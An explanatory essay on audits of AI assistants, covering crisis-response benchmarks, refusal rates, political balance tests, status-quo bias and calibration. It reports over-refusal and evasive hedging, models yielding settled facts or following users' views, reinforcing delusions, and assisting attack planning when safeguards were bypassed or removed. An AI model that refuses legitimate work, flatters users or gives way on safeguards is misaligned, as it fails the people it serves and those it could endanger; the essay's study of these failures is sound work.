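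Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and said its current model gave no actionable information beyond what a library or the open web would supply, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). OpenAI also replied that it had newer models in place. Results like these do go out of date quickly, but a newer model isn't necessarily more cautious. The US Government Accountability Office has since found that safeguards on four leading assistants could fail, as reported in IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Google's point about libraries is harder to answer, because if the same information is available elsewhere, a refusal may not have made any difference.

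### When the user is the person in danger

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how well an assistant protects someone who tells it about suicidal thoughts. That person needs a reply that acknowledges the danger and directs them towards human help, and a bare refusal does neither.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on replies of this kind. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. Each came with a list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of those items and added 1,731 of their own. Three AI judges, whose verdicts the researchers had compared with clinicians', then decided which items each reply met. A model's score is the weighted share of items its replies met.

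The median model scored 71.4%. Meta made both the highest scorer, Muse Spark 1.2 (88.4%), and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick (41.2%), so a user who knew only that Meta made a model would have had little idea how it would score.

The scores also varied greatly between parts of the task:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
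| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The typical model does about as well as the best one at avoiding harm and avoiding lectures, so the top two rows come close to a common floor. It does much worse at calming the situation down. Many replies were, in effect, inoffensive but of limited use.

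The bottom row also shows a convention of leaving out disclaimers, which may surprise people who think assistants hedge compulsively. In 22 of the 25 models, the pass rate for disclaimers was between 5.4% and 10.9%. Nothing technical forced this, since one model reached 84.6%. But it's unclear that leaving them out was a mistake, because the template for drafting the lists put a disclaimer item into every conversation, and the clinicians agreed only weakly about which replies had satisfied it.

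Press coverage focused on referrals. In TIME, Nix (2026), *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources. In the underlying data, when a model satisfied every item on recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item on practical resources 35.3% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 15.9% to 69.6%.

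A model that missed an item may still have offered some help, such as a general crisis line when the list called for a particular service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations at random and found some route to human help in 94.5% of them. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about 2% of the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis contained no route at all. This estimate excludes the roughly one-third of conversations in which models did not meet the standard for full recognition. Still, it suggests that most assistants point to human help once they notice the danger, though the quality of the referral depends on the model.

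Models may leave out some help because their standards differ from the clinicians'. The researchers showed each model its own reply and one that met an item the model had missed. In cases accounting for 85% of the lost score, the model could identify the reply that met the item when shown the item's wording, but didn't consider that reply the better message to send. Models often defended leaving out practical resources. The test doesn't establish whether the models or the clinicians had the better judgment.

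Filters can also fail by leaving the user without a reply. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. An audit that counted refusals would have credited the model for every empty response.

*DistressBench* covers simulated conversations in English and assumes American crisis services. It also favors longer replies because they have more chances to satisfy an item, although someone in acute distress may not read a long reply. The leading model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the field, and a simple adjustment for length would move it from first place to seventh.

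In August 2026 Transluce, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of how different generations of models behave. It used more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. Protection has improved across the industry, but the newest models still differ enough that a user's safety depends heavily on the choice of product.

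The remaining lapses tended to occur when a model treated the situation as a practical task, such as helping with creative writing that appeared to be about the user's own death. Transluce also used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare consumer apps with the programming interfaces that most auditors use. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but otherwise weren't generally safer. This makes audits through the interfaces more informative about ordinary use, at least for crises.

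A November 2026 test of ChatGPT had worse results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) attributes the test to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, which seems to be the same organization as CCDH. The group judged 41% of replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when its testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. The alerts OpenAI had promised to send parents almost never came. These results don't necessarily contradict Transluce's. The simulated users were children, and an overall count of harmful replies depends on what the testers consider harmful, whereas Transluce counted particular behaviors. Both tests suggest that protection is most reliable when the danger is obvious and the user isn't trying to get around the safeguards.

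### Models that anyone can download

Companies can update an assistant that runs on their own computers, but they lose that control over an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. *The Safety Divide*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an organization that campaigns against antisemitism, covers 17 such models. ADL researchers sent each model ten prompts, ten times each, ranging from hateful stereotypes to requests for dangerous information.

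The models' behavior depended strongly on the topic. ADL classed 68% of replies to a question about illegal firearm parts as harmful, compared with 14% of replies to a request for Holocaust denial material. None of the models refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. On an overall "guardrail score" out of 100, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest at 84 and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest at 57. Commercial chatbots also vary, and Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last in a separate ADL ranking.

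The guardrail score has a peculiarity that affects how to read it. It combines the refusal rate, the rate of harmful content and the rate of "evasion", meaning replies that supply the material behind a phrase such as "for educational purposes only":

score = W × refusal + V × (1 − evasion) + (1 − W − V) × (1 − harmful)

W and V are the weights that ADL gives to refusal and evasion for a given prompt. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect 1. A model that answers without any harm or evasion gets 1 − W, so it loses points for being useful. The penalty makes sense for a request that no assistant should fulfil, but not for one with a safe answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 largely by refusing nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of the results.

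Among the OpenAI commercial models used for comparison, GPT-4o refused 82% of the time and produced no harmful content by ADL's count. The newer GPT-5 refused 69% of the time, and its rate of harmful content was 26%. On one prompt, the refusal rate fell from 40% to zero. ADL suggests that this may be because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are partial or general answers instead of flat refusals. ADL assessed replies partly by scanning them for words such as "weapon" and "suicide", so a careful answer could look like a dangerous one. It acknowledges that it may have misclassified some replies despite human checks. A fall in refusals could mean that a model has become less safe, or that it now declines the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest.

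For open-weight models, even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against deliberate misuse. Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The safeguards may still help people who use an unmodified model in another company's product, often without knowing it.

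### Whether refusals prevent harm

In all of these audits, the testers wrote the requests themselves and judged only the replies, so they can tell whether an assistant withheld help but not whether anybody was safer as a result. Rein and colleagues explicitly say that they do not claim a correlation with real-world harm.

For dangerous knowledge, the relevant comparison is with what a person could do without an assistant. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance.

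On its face, this supports Google's argument about libraries. If AI help adds little to what the internet provides, refusing to help prevents little. But so few people finished in either group that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not significantly. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the result sets no upper limit on how much a current one could help.

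The trial's implications for refusals depend on the safeguards its models were running. If the models answered freely, the result suggests that refusals would have prevented little harm, at least among novices using those models. If the models held back the most useful steps, their refusals might be one reason the AI group did no better. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, so they did not directly measure the effect of refusals. To do that, researchers would have to give one group a model with its safeguards on and another group the same model with them off.

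Actual attacks are weaker evidence but harder to ignore. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 2025 explosion in Las Vegas and a school stabbing in Finland in which the attackers had used chatbots to prepare. Such cases show that the danger is real, but not whether the attackers would have given up or looked elsewhere if the chatbots had refused.

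The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026 suggests one reason to doubt that refusals prevent harm. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over concerns about violent activity, which amounts to refusing every request. The attacker opened a second account and carried on. OpenAI had not told the police because, it said, it had seen no sign of credible and imminent planning. If anything could have helped at that stage, it may have been a warning to someone else, such as the police.

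An answer to a medical question can itself cause harm. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 16 physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Refusing every question would have prevented the unsafe answers but also withheld the sound ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the patients would have done next, since a refusal may do far more harm to someone who then guesses the dose than to someone who calls a nurse.

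The same article covers a review that Diel, Torous and colleagues published in August 2026. They found 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots and listed 22 kinds of harm, but concluded that it remains unclear how often false claims, bias and flattery occur and how they affect users. Without those figures, researchers can't estimate how much harm refusals and referrals prevent. For now, the case for using them in a crisis rests on clinical judgment. That is a reasonable basis for telling a suicidal person how to reach help, because a referral has little downside and could save a life, but a much weaker one for refusing a biologist's question.

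### From shared habit to legal duty

Legislators have acted without waiting for outcome data. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, counts two US state laws that require a protocol for users in crisis. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol to prevent companion chatbots from producing suicidal or self-harm content, including by referring users to crisis services. Both laws also require operators to remind users, in certain circumstances, that they are talking to a machine.

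These laws make parts of the convention compulsory for companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. How far the laws apply to general-purpose assistants is open to argument. They don't address balance on political questions or set a common standard for refusing dangerous technical requests.

They also regulate the procedure more than the result. An operator whose chatbot gives everyone a generic hotline number might comply, even if its replies would miss many items on a *DistressBench* list. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued during the previous year. Those counts will show how often the duty applies, but not how many people called or whether the call helped.

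Courts may set further minimums. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. If such cases succeed, a company's public promises about its safeguards could become enforceable in practice, even if no chatbot law covers the product. One drawback is that companies might then promise less.

A legal minimum makes assistants more alike by design. For crisis referrals this seems harmless, because nobody is worse off for getting the same telephone number from two companies. A legal duty to refuse would be riskier, because any mistake about what to refuse would affect every assistant at once.

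### The cost of refusing too much

The charge that assistants suppress discussion is easiest to test on social and political topics. AI Watchman, an auditing system that tracks refusals over time, tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, the equivalent of about 5 to 16 issues. AI Watchman also detected changes over time, including some the companies hadn't announced. An audit therefore describes a model's refusals only at the time it was run, and users have no dependable way to learn that those refusals have since changed.

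Specialists may meet refusals more often than people who discuss politics. *RefusalBench* uses legitimate prompts from biology, where ordinary research questions can resemble dangerous ones. The company that made a model was the most important influence on whether it refused. If one company's model declines a question, another's may accept it, but this doesn't help researchers whose university or employer has licensed only one product.

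A user refused by one company's assistant may be refused by all of them, even if their overall refusal rates differ widely. A strict assistant could decline everything a lenient one declines, plus more. Every assistant would then refuse the questions that look most alarming. Only results for each prompt would show whether refusals overlap this way.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) examines a less familiar kind of over-refusal, in which a model refuses to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule. As an invented example, suppose a landlord forbids tenants to discuss their rents with each other, and a tenant asks how to compare rents without being caught. A person would probably ask whether the landlord had any right to make such a rule. The study found that models tend to refuse requests to evade rules without giving enough weight to whether the rule deserves obedience.

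That tendency could matter more than its share of requests suggests. The people who most need help against a bad rule are often those with the least power to change it. If assistants from several companies all side with the rule, they favor whoever wrote it. The models' caution has some justification, because an assistant hears only one side and can't check whether the rule is as absurd as the user claims. But the assistant could explain how to challenge the rule, or how the law applies to it, without assuming the user's account is true.

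These cases are the basis for the charge of *epistemic paternalism*, which means interfering with what people can learn, for their own good and without asking them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the idea in 1991, using the example of court rules that keep some evidence from jurors. He thought such interference could sometimes be justified, and refusing to help a teenager plan a suicide is about as strong a case as one could find. The charge is stronger when an assistant refuses a competent adult who asks about a political idea, or a professional who asks about their own field, and stronger still if every provider makes the same decision.

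The usual reply is that assistants now rarely refuse to discuss ideas, and AI Watchman's figures support this. A resident asking about rent control will almost certainly get an answer. A low average would be less reassuring if the few refusals all involved one group's concerns, but even a 3.9% refusal rate is too low for refusal to be the main way assistants narrow public debate.

One weakness of the reply is that replacing refusals with partial answers lowers the refusal rate without necessarily giving users more of what they asked for. Users may also not realize they need to look elsewhere, which a refusal would make clear. Withholding information may be the purpose of a partial answer to a dangerous request, but on contested questions, auditors who track refusal rates could miss paternalism that continues in partial answers.

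### Similar rules, different thresholds

Companies agree fairly well about which categories of request call for caution, but their assistants differ in how readily they recognize that a request belongs to a forbidden category and in what they do next. After the CCDH test, Meta said that its policies prohibit its AIs from promoting or facilitating violent acts, and any of its rivals would say much the same. Yet Meta AI had assisted in 97% of its replies in the test.

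Assistants' refusals are therefore similar mainly in the categories of request they cover. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 68% on the same violent scenarios, and companies also differed widely on legitimate biology. The wording varies too, apart from a few stock phrases. My AI's curt replies and Claude's long ones, for example, share little except the word "can't". The evidence supports a safety floor for someone who states an obvious personal danger in plain terms, but not against an attacker who is willing to switch products. It also gives little support to the monoculture view, because assistants answer nearly all questions about ideas.

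## Tests of balance and hedging

Since assistants answer nearly all political questions, their influence on public debate depends mostly on what the answers contain. Testers usually study the answers with *paired prompts*, sending a model the same request from two opposing sides and comparing the replies. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favor of rent control and the other for an essay against it. If the first essay has four developed arguments and the second has one paragraph and an apology, the model has favored a side, even if every sentence in both essays is true.

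### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A language model graded whether the two replies in each pair matched in depth and quality (even-handedness), whether each reply acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the tested model refused. Fortune (2025) linked the announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", so the company had a commercial reason to score well.

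Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Despite the two Claude models' similar scores, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can therefore be even-handed across a pair of prompts without giving a balanced reply to either. This matters because a user normally sends only one of the two prompts.

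The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on a sample of 250 prompts. The results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down. Since the grade for such a pair can depend on which model grades it, a gap of two or three points between companies means little.

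OpenAI had taken a different approach a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five slants each, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Its grader checked responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

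OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the same estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political responses.

Both companies wrote the rules and used their own models as graders. OpenAI tested only its own models, focused on American English, and left out answers that rely on web search. Its rule against selective coverage addresses framing, but the grader still has to decide which viewpoints an answer should have covered.

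### Newer tests and harder conditions

Anthropic's later scores have barely changed. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and in June it described Sonnet 5 as similar to earlier models on bias. Scores this close to 100% can't distinguish between good models, so the more informative tests of 2026 used different conditions.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) adapted Anthropic's rubric and measured whether a model hedged or refused more on one side of an issue than on the other. It found that political neutrality changed with the language of the prompt, so a model's score in English may not hold in other languages.

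*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 5,600 pairs of prompts describing legally equivalent actions by different countries. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the difference arose because models refused to answer or rejected the question's premise more often for one country than for another.

Poor information can also make a model less balanced. In *Polistemics* (2026), which covers elections in Germany and the Netherlands, models that received good source material scored 94% to 99% for each German party. The gaps between parties widened when the material was vague, contradictory or missing. In the worst case, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke than on the other parties. This problem may especially affect small parties if less has been written about them.

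Other researchers have told their graders to look for omissions. The graders in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compare what a model includes, leaves out or puts first on left-wing and right-wing topics. Those in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) flag hedging that falls on one side only. These checks come closer to measuring framing than a comparison of length and tone does, but they still assume that an issue has two sides.

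### Essays on request, and advice

A paired prompt usually asks for an argument, but a resident undecided about rent control wants advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave the same way when arguing and when advising. They first forced each of six models to pick a side on 220 contested questions. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a stated side or to help a user who was leaning one way.

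Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score favors the side that the model had picked. Suppose a reply scores *a* when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* when the user leans the other way. Two numbers then describe the model's behavior:

own influence = (a + b) / 2

user influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that always follows the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that scores +3 and +1 has an own influence of 2 and a user influence of 1, because it shifts somewhat with the user but favors the same side either way.

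When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average user influence of 3.87. When a user wanted help thinking a question through, they diverged:

| Model | Typical behavior on public policy | Replies criticizing the user's view that disclosed a view of the model's own (all topics) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Follows the user | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Follows the user | 8% |
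| Ministral 14B | Follows the user | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Pushes its own side | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gives no verdict | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gives no verdict | 0% |

Sonnet and Muse gave no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies, but possibly for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Across all topics and models, replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position 46% of the time when the model had picked the opposing side, compared with 16% when it had picked the user's side.

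These results count against a simple version of the monoculture view. Only two of the six models were usually balanced on policy questions, in the sense of withholding a verdict, and a resident who switched from GPT to Grok could get quite different advice. If the models shared a habit of following the user, they would strengthen the opinions people already had rather than give everyone the same one.

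A forced choice may create a preference where a model had none, but Pradhan and colleagues found some evidence against this. In the three models they could inspect internally, a simple classifier could detect the chosen side from the model's activity. For Ministral, which followed users almost completely on policy, the classifier was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers turned off or minimized the models' reasoning and used the commercial models through APIs, so the results may not hold for the consumer apps.

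### Who decides which sides exist

A model could write equally strong essays for and against rent control and never mention public housing. It would score perfectly on a paired test, because the test compares only the two sides the tester chose in advance. To detect the omission, a tester needs a list of views from another source.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the range of people's viewpoints an answer represents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable to discuss. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since an answer that covered everything would be too long to read, but a reader of a typical answer would still miss most of the views other people hold.

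*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* also reports a correlation of −0.41 between viewpoint coverage and political neutrality, so models that covered more viewpoints tended to be more slanted. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that covering many views differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, but with only eight models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

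Coverage scores depend on whose list of views the tester uses. A list drawn up by homeowners, for example, might never mention housing co-operatives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests separate lists for different groups. It also recommends checking that people hold or would defend the views a model offers, so that the model can't score well by inventing positions or rewording the same one.

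Models may omit some views even when a user's task calls for them. *POW* (2025) tested models with tasks designed to draw out political positions indirectly. Most seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian-left or right-liberal perspectives, although some companies' models covered a wider range than others. The six models Pradhan tested argued any side they were given, so the gap may reflect what models offer without a direct request more than what they can write.

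### What balance protects against

The main argument for balance is scale. A slanted newspaper columnist reaches that newspaper's readers, and rival columnists respond. If a hundred million people asked one assistant about a referendum and a slanted answer changed one vote in a hundred, a single company's training choices would have moved a million votes, perhaps without anyone at the company intending it. Different companies' slants might partly cancel out, unless they all leaned the same way. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions with party votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain and found consistent center-left tendencies.

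Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested whether balanced answers satisfy people who disagree. They defined a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. More than 7,400 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, without knowing which model had written them. Approval ran from 0 to 1:

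| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT by default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude by default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok by default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side rated a balanced answer only about six points below one that argued its own case, and far above one that argued the other side's. Liberals liked the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did. High scores on the companies' own tests evidently don't guarantee that both sides will find an answer equally acceptable.

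Approval is a limited measure because it can't reveal an option that neither side knew was missing, and the balanced answers had exactly two sides because the researchers asked for two. Balance also lowered approval more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". Anyone might say that about a question they feel strongly about, though it is true of some questions.

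### False balance and the limits of neutrality

*False balance* means presenting a settled question as if it were open, or a weak position as if it were as credible as a strong one. Paired tests can reward this. Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. A model gets full marks for even-handedness if it writes two equally persuasive essays, but loses marks if it corrects the false claim in the first request. Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing disputes about values. They would ask whether people favor carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing.

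Real questions often mix values and facts. Whether a city should adopt rent control depends partly on values and partly on evidence about how it affects new construction. A good answer could balance the values while saying plainly which factual claims are well supported. OpenAI's rule that the attention given to a view should follow its acceptance and evidence is broadly consistent with this approach, though a view's level of acceptance can differ from the strength of its evidence.

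Assistants may also abandon a settled fact because the user objects to it. In November 2026, Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) and Thornhill Verma's *AI chatbots drop climate facts under pressure* (2026) both reported on chatbots giving way when users pushed back on climate. This is a lack of firmness more than a lack of balance, so a rule about presenting both sides wouldn't necessarily fix it. The effect on the user can be similar, though, because a well-supported claim ends up presented as one opinion among several.

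Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no rule could make an assistant fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to favor whoever is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden. Training data and human ratings add further biases.

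Some answers can be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they compare eight ways of approximating it. One is to present every reasonable view in each answer, which risks overload and false balance. Another is to keep a variety of models in use, so that neutrality is a property of the whole market instead of each answer. They express this as a minimum variance between the models' outputs.

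The two approaches can conflict. If every company trained its assistant to give the same balanced summary, each answer would become more neutral, but assistants would differ less from one another. Stray and colleagues prefer widely trusted sources to rival sources that each serve a hostile camp, though they don't want every AI to be neutral. A mix of balanced general assistants and some openly partisan ones seems reasonable on that view, but it would work only if people used more than one assistant, or at least knew which kind they were using.

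### Towards the experts, or towards the middle

Some people welcome the prospect of assistants drawing public opinion towards expert and moderate positions. They argue that social media rewards outrage, while an assistant gives a conspiracy theorist and a professor much the same patient, well-sourced answer. If rival assistants all did this, their similarity would be a public benefit.

Evidence that conversations have this effect is limited. According to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, Australian researchers found that talking to ChatGPT could shift climate sceptics' views, but the changes were small and inconsistent and tended to fade. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check climate claims. Answers with more cues of authority were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes,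 but the cues may not have caused the difference.

A pull towards expert opinion is also different from a pull towards moderate opinion. The expert position on whether humans are warming the planet is far from the midpoint of public argument. There is no expert answer to the central moral question about abortion, and a pull towards the middle would favor people who were already there. The center-left tendencies in the parliamentary study fit neither description neatly.

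Critics see this tendency to favor expert consensus as conformity to institutions. Expert consensus is usually a better guide than a stranger's hunch, but it can be wrong, as it was when stomach researchers trusted the 1954 ulcer study. The tendency does least harm when an assistant explains why experts agree and what would change their minds, because readers can then notice if the reasons are weak.

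### The same policy, old and new

The strongest evidence that rival assistants share a lean in substance concerns a preference for the status quo, rather than for the left or right. Wynes, Shah and Milardović (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026) tested whether chatbots have this preference. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when it is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

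ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment on six chatbots. The researchers combined four topics, three user roles and two phrasings to make 24 scenarios. They ran each scenario with trade-offs of every size from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot. The chatbots favored going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new.

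ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a favorable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone imply a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares otherwise identical prompts. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers. This figure calls for cautious interpretation because the size of the trade-off must account for much of the remaining variation. However, two newer models also showed the pattern.

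Some preference for existing policies is sensible, because repeal has costs and a policy's existence suggests that somebody once judged it worthwhile. The chatbots' answers may also reflect a bias toward inaction, since keeping a policy usually means doing nothing. PsyPost describes research on moral dilemmas in which models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did, and their answers also depended on whether the same choice was worded as a "yes" or a "no". Neither explanation requires a trained habit of caution, so the result can't be attributed to balance or hedging without further experiments.

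Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the lean. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) notes that chatbots recommended electric vehicles more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

A paired test could miss this lean toward existing policy, because a model might write equally good essays for and against the turbine pause and still advise every government to keep its current policy. On rent control, such a model would advise cities that have it to keep it and cities that lack it to hold off. Policies would still differ between cities, at least at first, but fewer cities would try anything new.

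### A critic's test of evasive answers

*Artificial Barriers to Intelligence*, an essay by Stanley, reports a test of the complaint that assistants dodge politically awkward questions. It appeared in Quillette, a magazine often critical of progressive institutions. In October 2025, Stanley put ten questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 in nine trials, on subjects including immigration, colonial rule and sex differences. Two control questions covered photosynthesis and the Pythagorean theorem. The models always answered the controls directly but evaded 31% to 78% of the test questions. When Stanley then insisted on a direct answer, they gave one in 39% to 80% of those cases.

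The controls are the main weakness. Photosynthesis is both apolitical and uncontested, so the comparison can't show whether the models were avoiding politics or just being cautious about hard questions. A better control would be a disputed question with no political charge, such as why a particular ancient city declined. Stanley also chose questions he expected to cause trouble, and included no matching set that might embarrass the other side. Including both sets would have shown whether the models evade conservative conclusions or controversial ones generally.

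Stanley argues that genuine uncertainty would have remained after the follow-up. But assistants often do what users ask, so a demand for directness can produce a confident answer whether or not the evidence supports one. Stanley later asked the models to review the study and treated their criticism of its method as further evasion, which leaves no way for such criticism to count as valid.

The essay does identify a real fault. When asked whether selection by merit and selection by quota are logically compatible, an assistant replied that the topic was nuanced and that people define merit differently. It could have given the common definitions and said which of them conflict with quotas, as it did when pressed. However, the wide range in evasion rates suggests that the extent of this habit varies by company.

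### When a hedge is informative

On factual questions, testers can compare an assistant's hedging with whether its answers are correct. An assistant is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely should be true. Hedges such as "may" and "it's possible that" don't state a probability, but testers can still check whether they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

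Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. It hedges on 80 of the wrong ones. How much a hedge tells the reader then depends on how often it also hedges when it is right:

| | Hedges on 70% of right answers | Hedges on 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 630 | 90 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 11% | 47% |
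| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 7% | 2% |

In the first case, a hedge raises the chance of error only from 10% to 11%, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it and might reasonably start ignoring hedges. In the second, nearly half of the hedged answers are wrong and each one is worth checking. The assistant flags the same number of errors in both cases. The general formula, where e is the share of answers that are wrong and w and r are the shares of wrong and right answers that carry a hedge, is:

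chance of error after a hedge = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

Tests of political balance don't usually check whether the claims a model hedges are doubtful. The rubric in *Clash of Languages*, for example, rates how much a reply hedges and compares the two sides. *Polistemics* comes closer because it scores epistemic calibration, roughly how well an answer's confidence fits the information behind it. The differences it found between parties came mainly from calibration and faithfulness to the source material, and little from impartiality. So a model can treat parties unequally by being more open about gaps in its information for one than for another, even if its tone towards both is fair.

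Older evidence suggests that post-training can weaken calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4's base model assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, and that the match was worse after post-training. The test covered only one model's internal probabilities, which may differ from the confidence it expresses in words, and current assistants may be better or worse calibrated.

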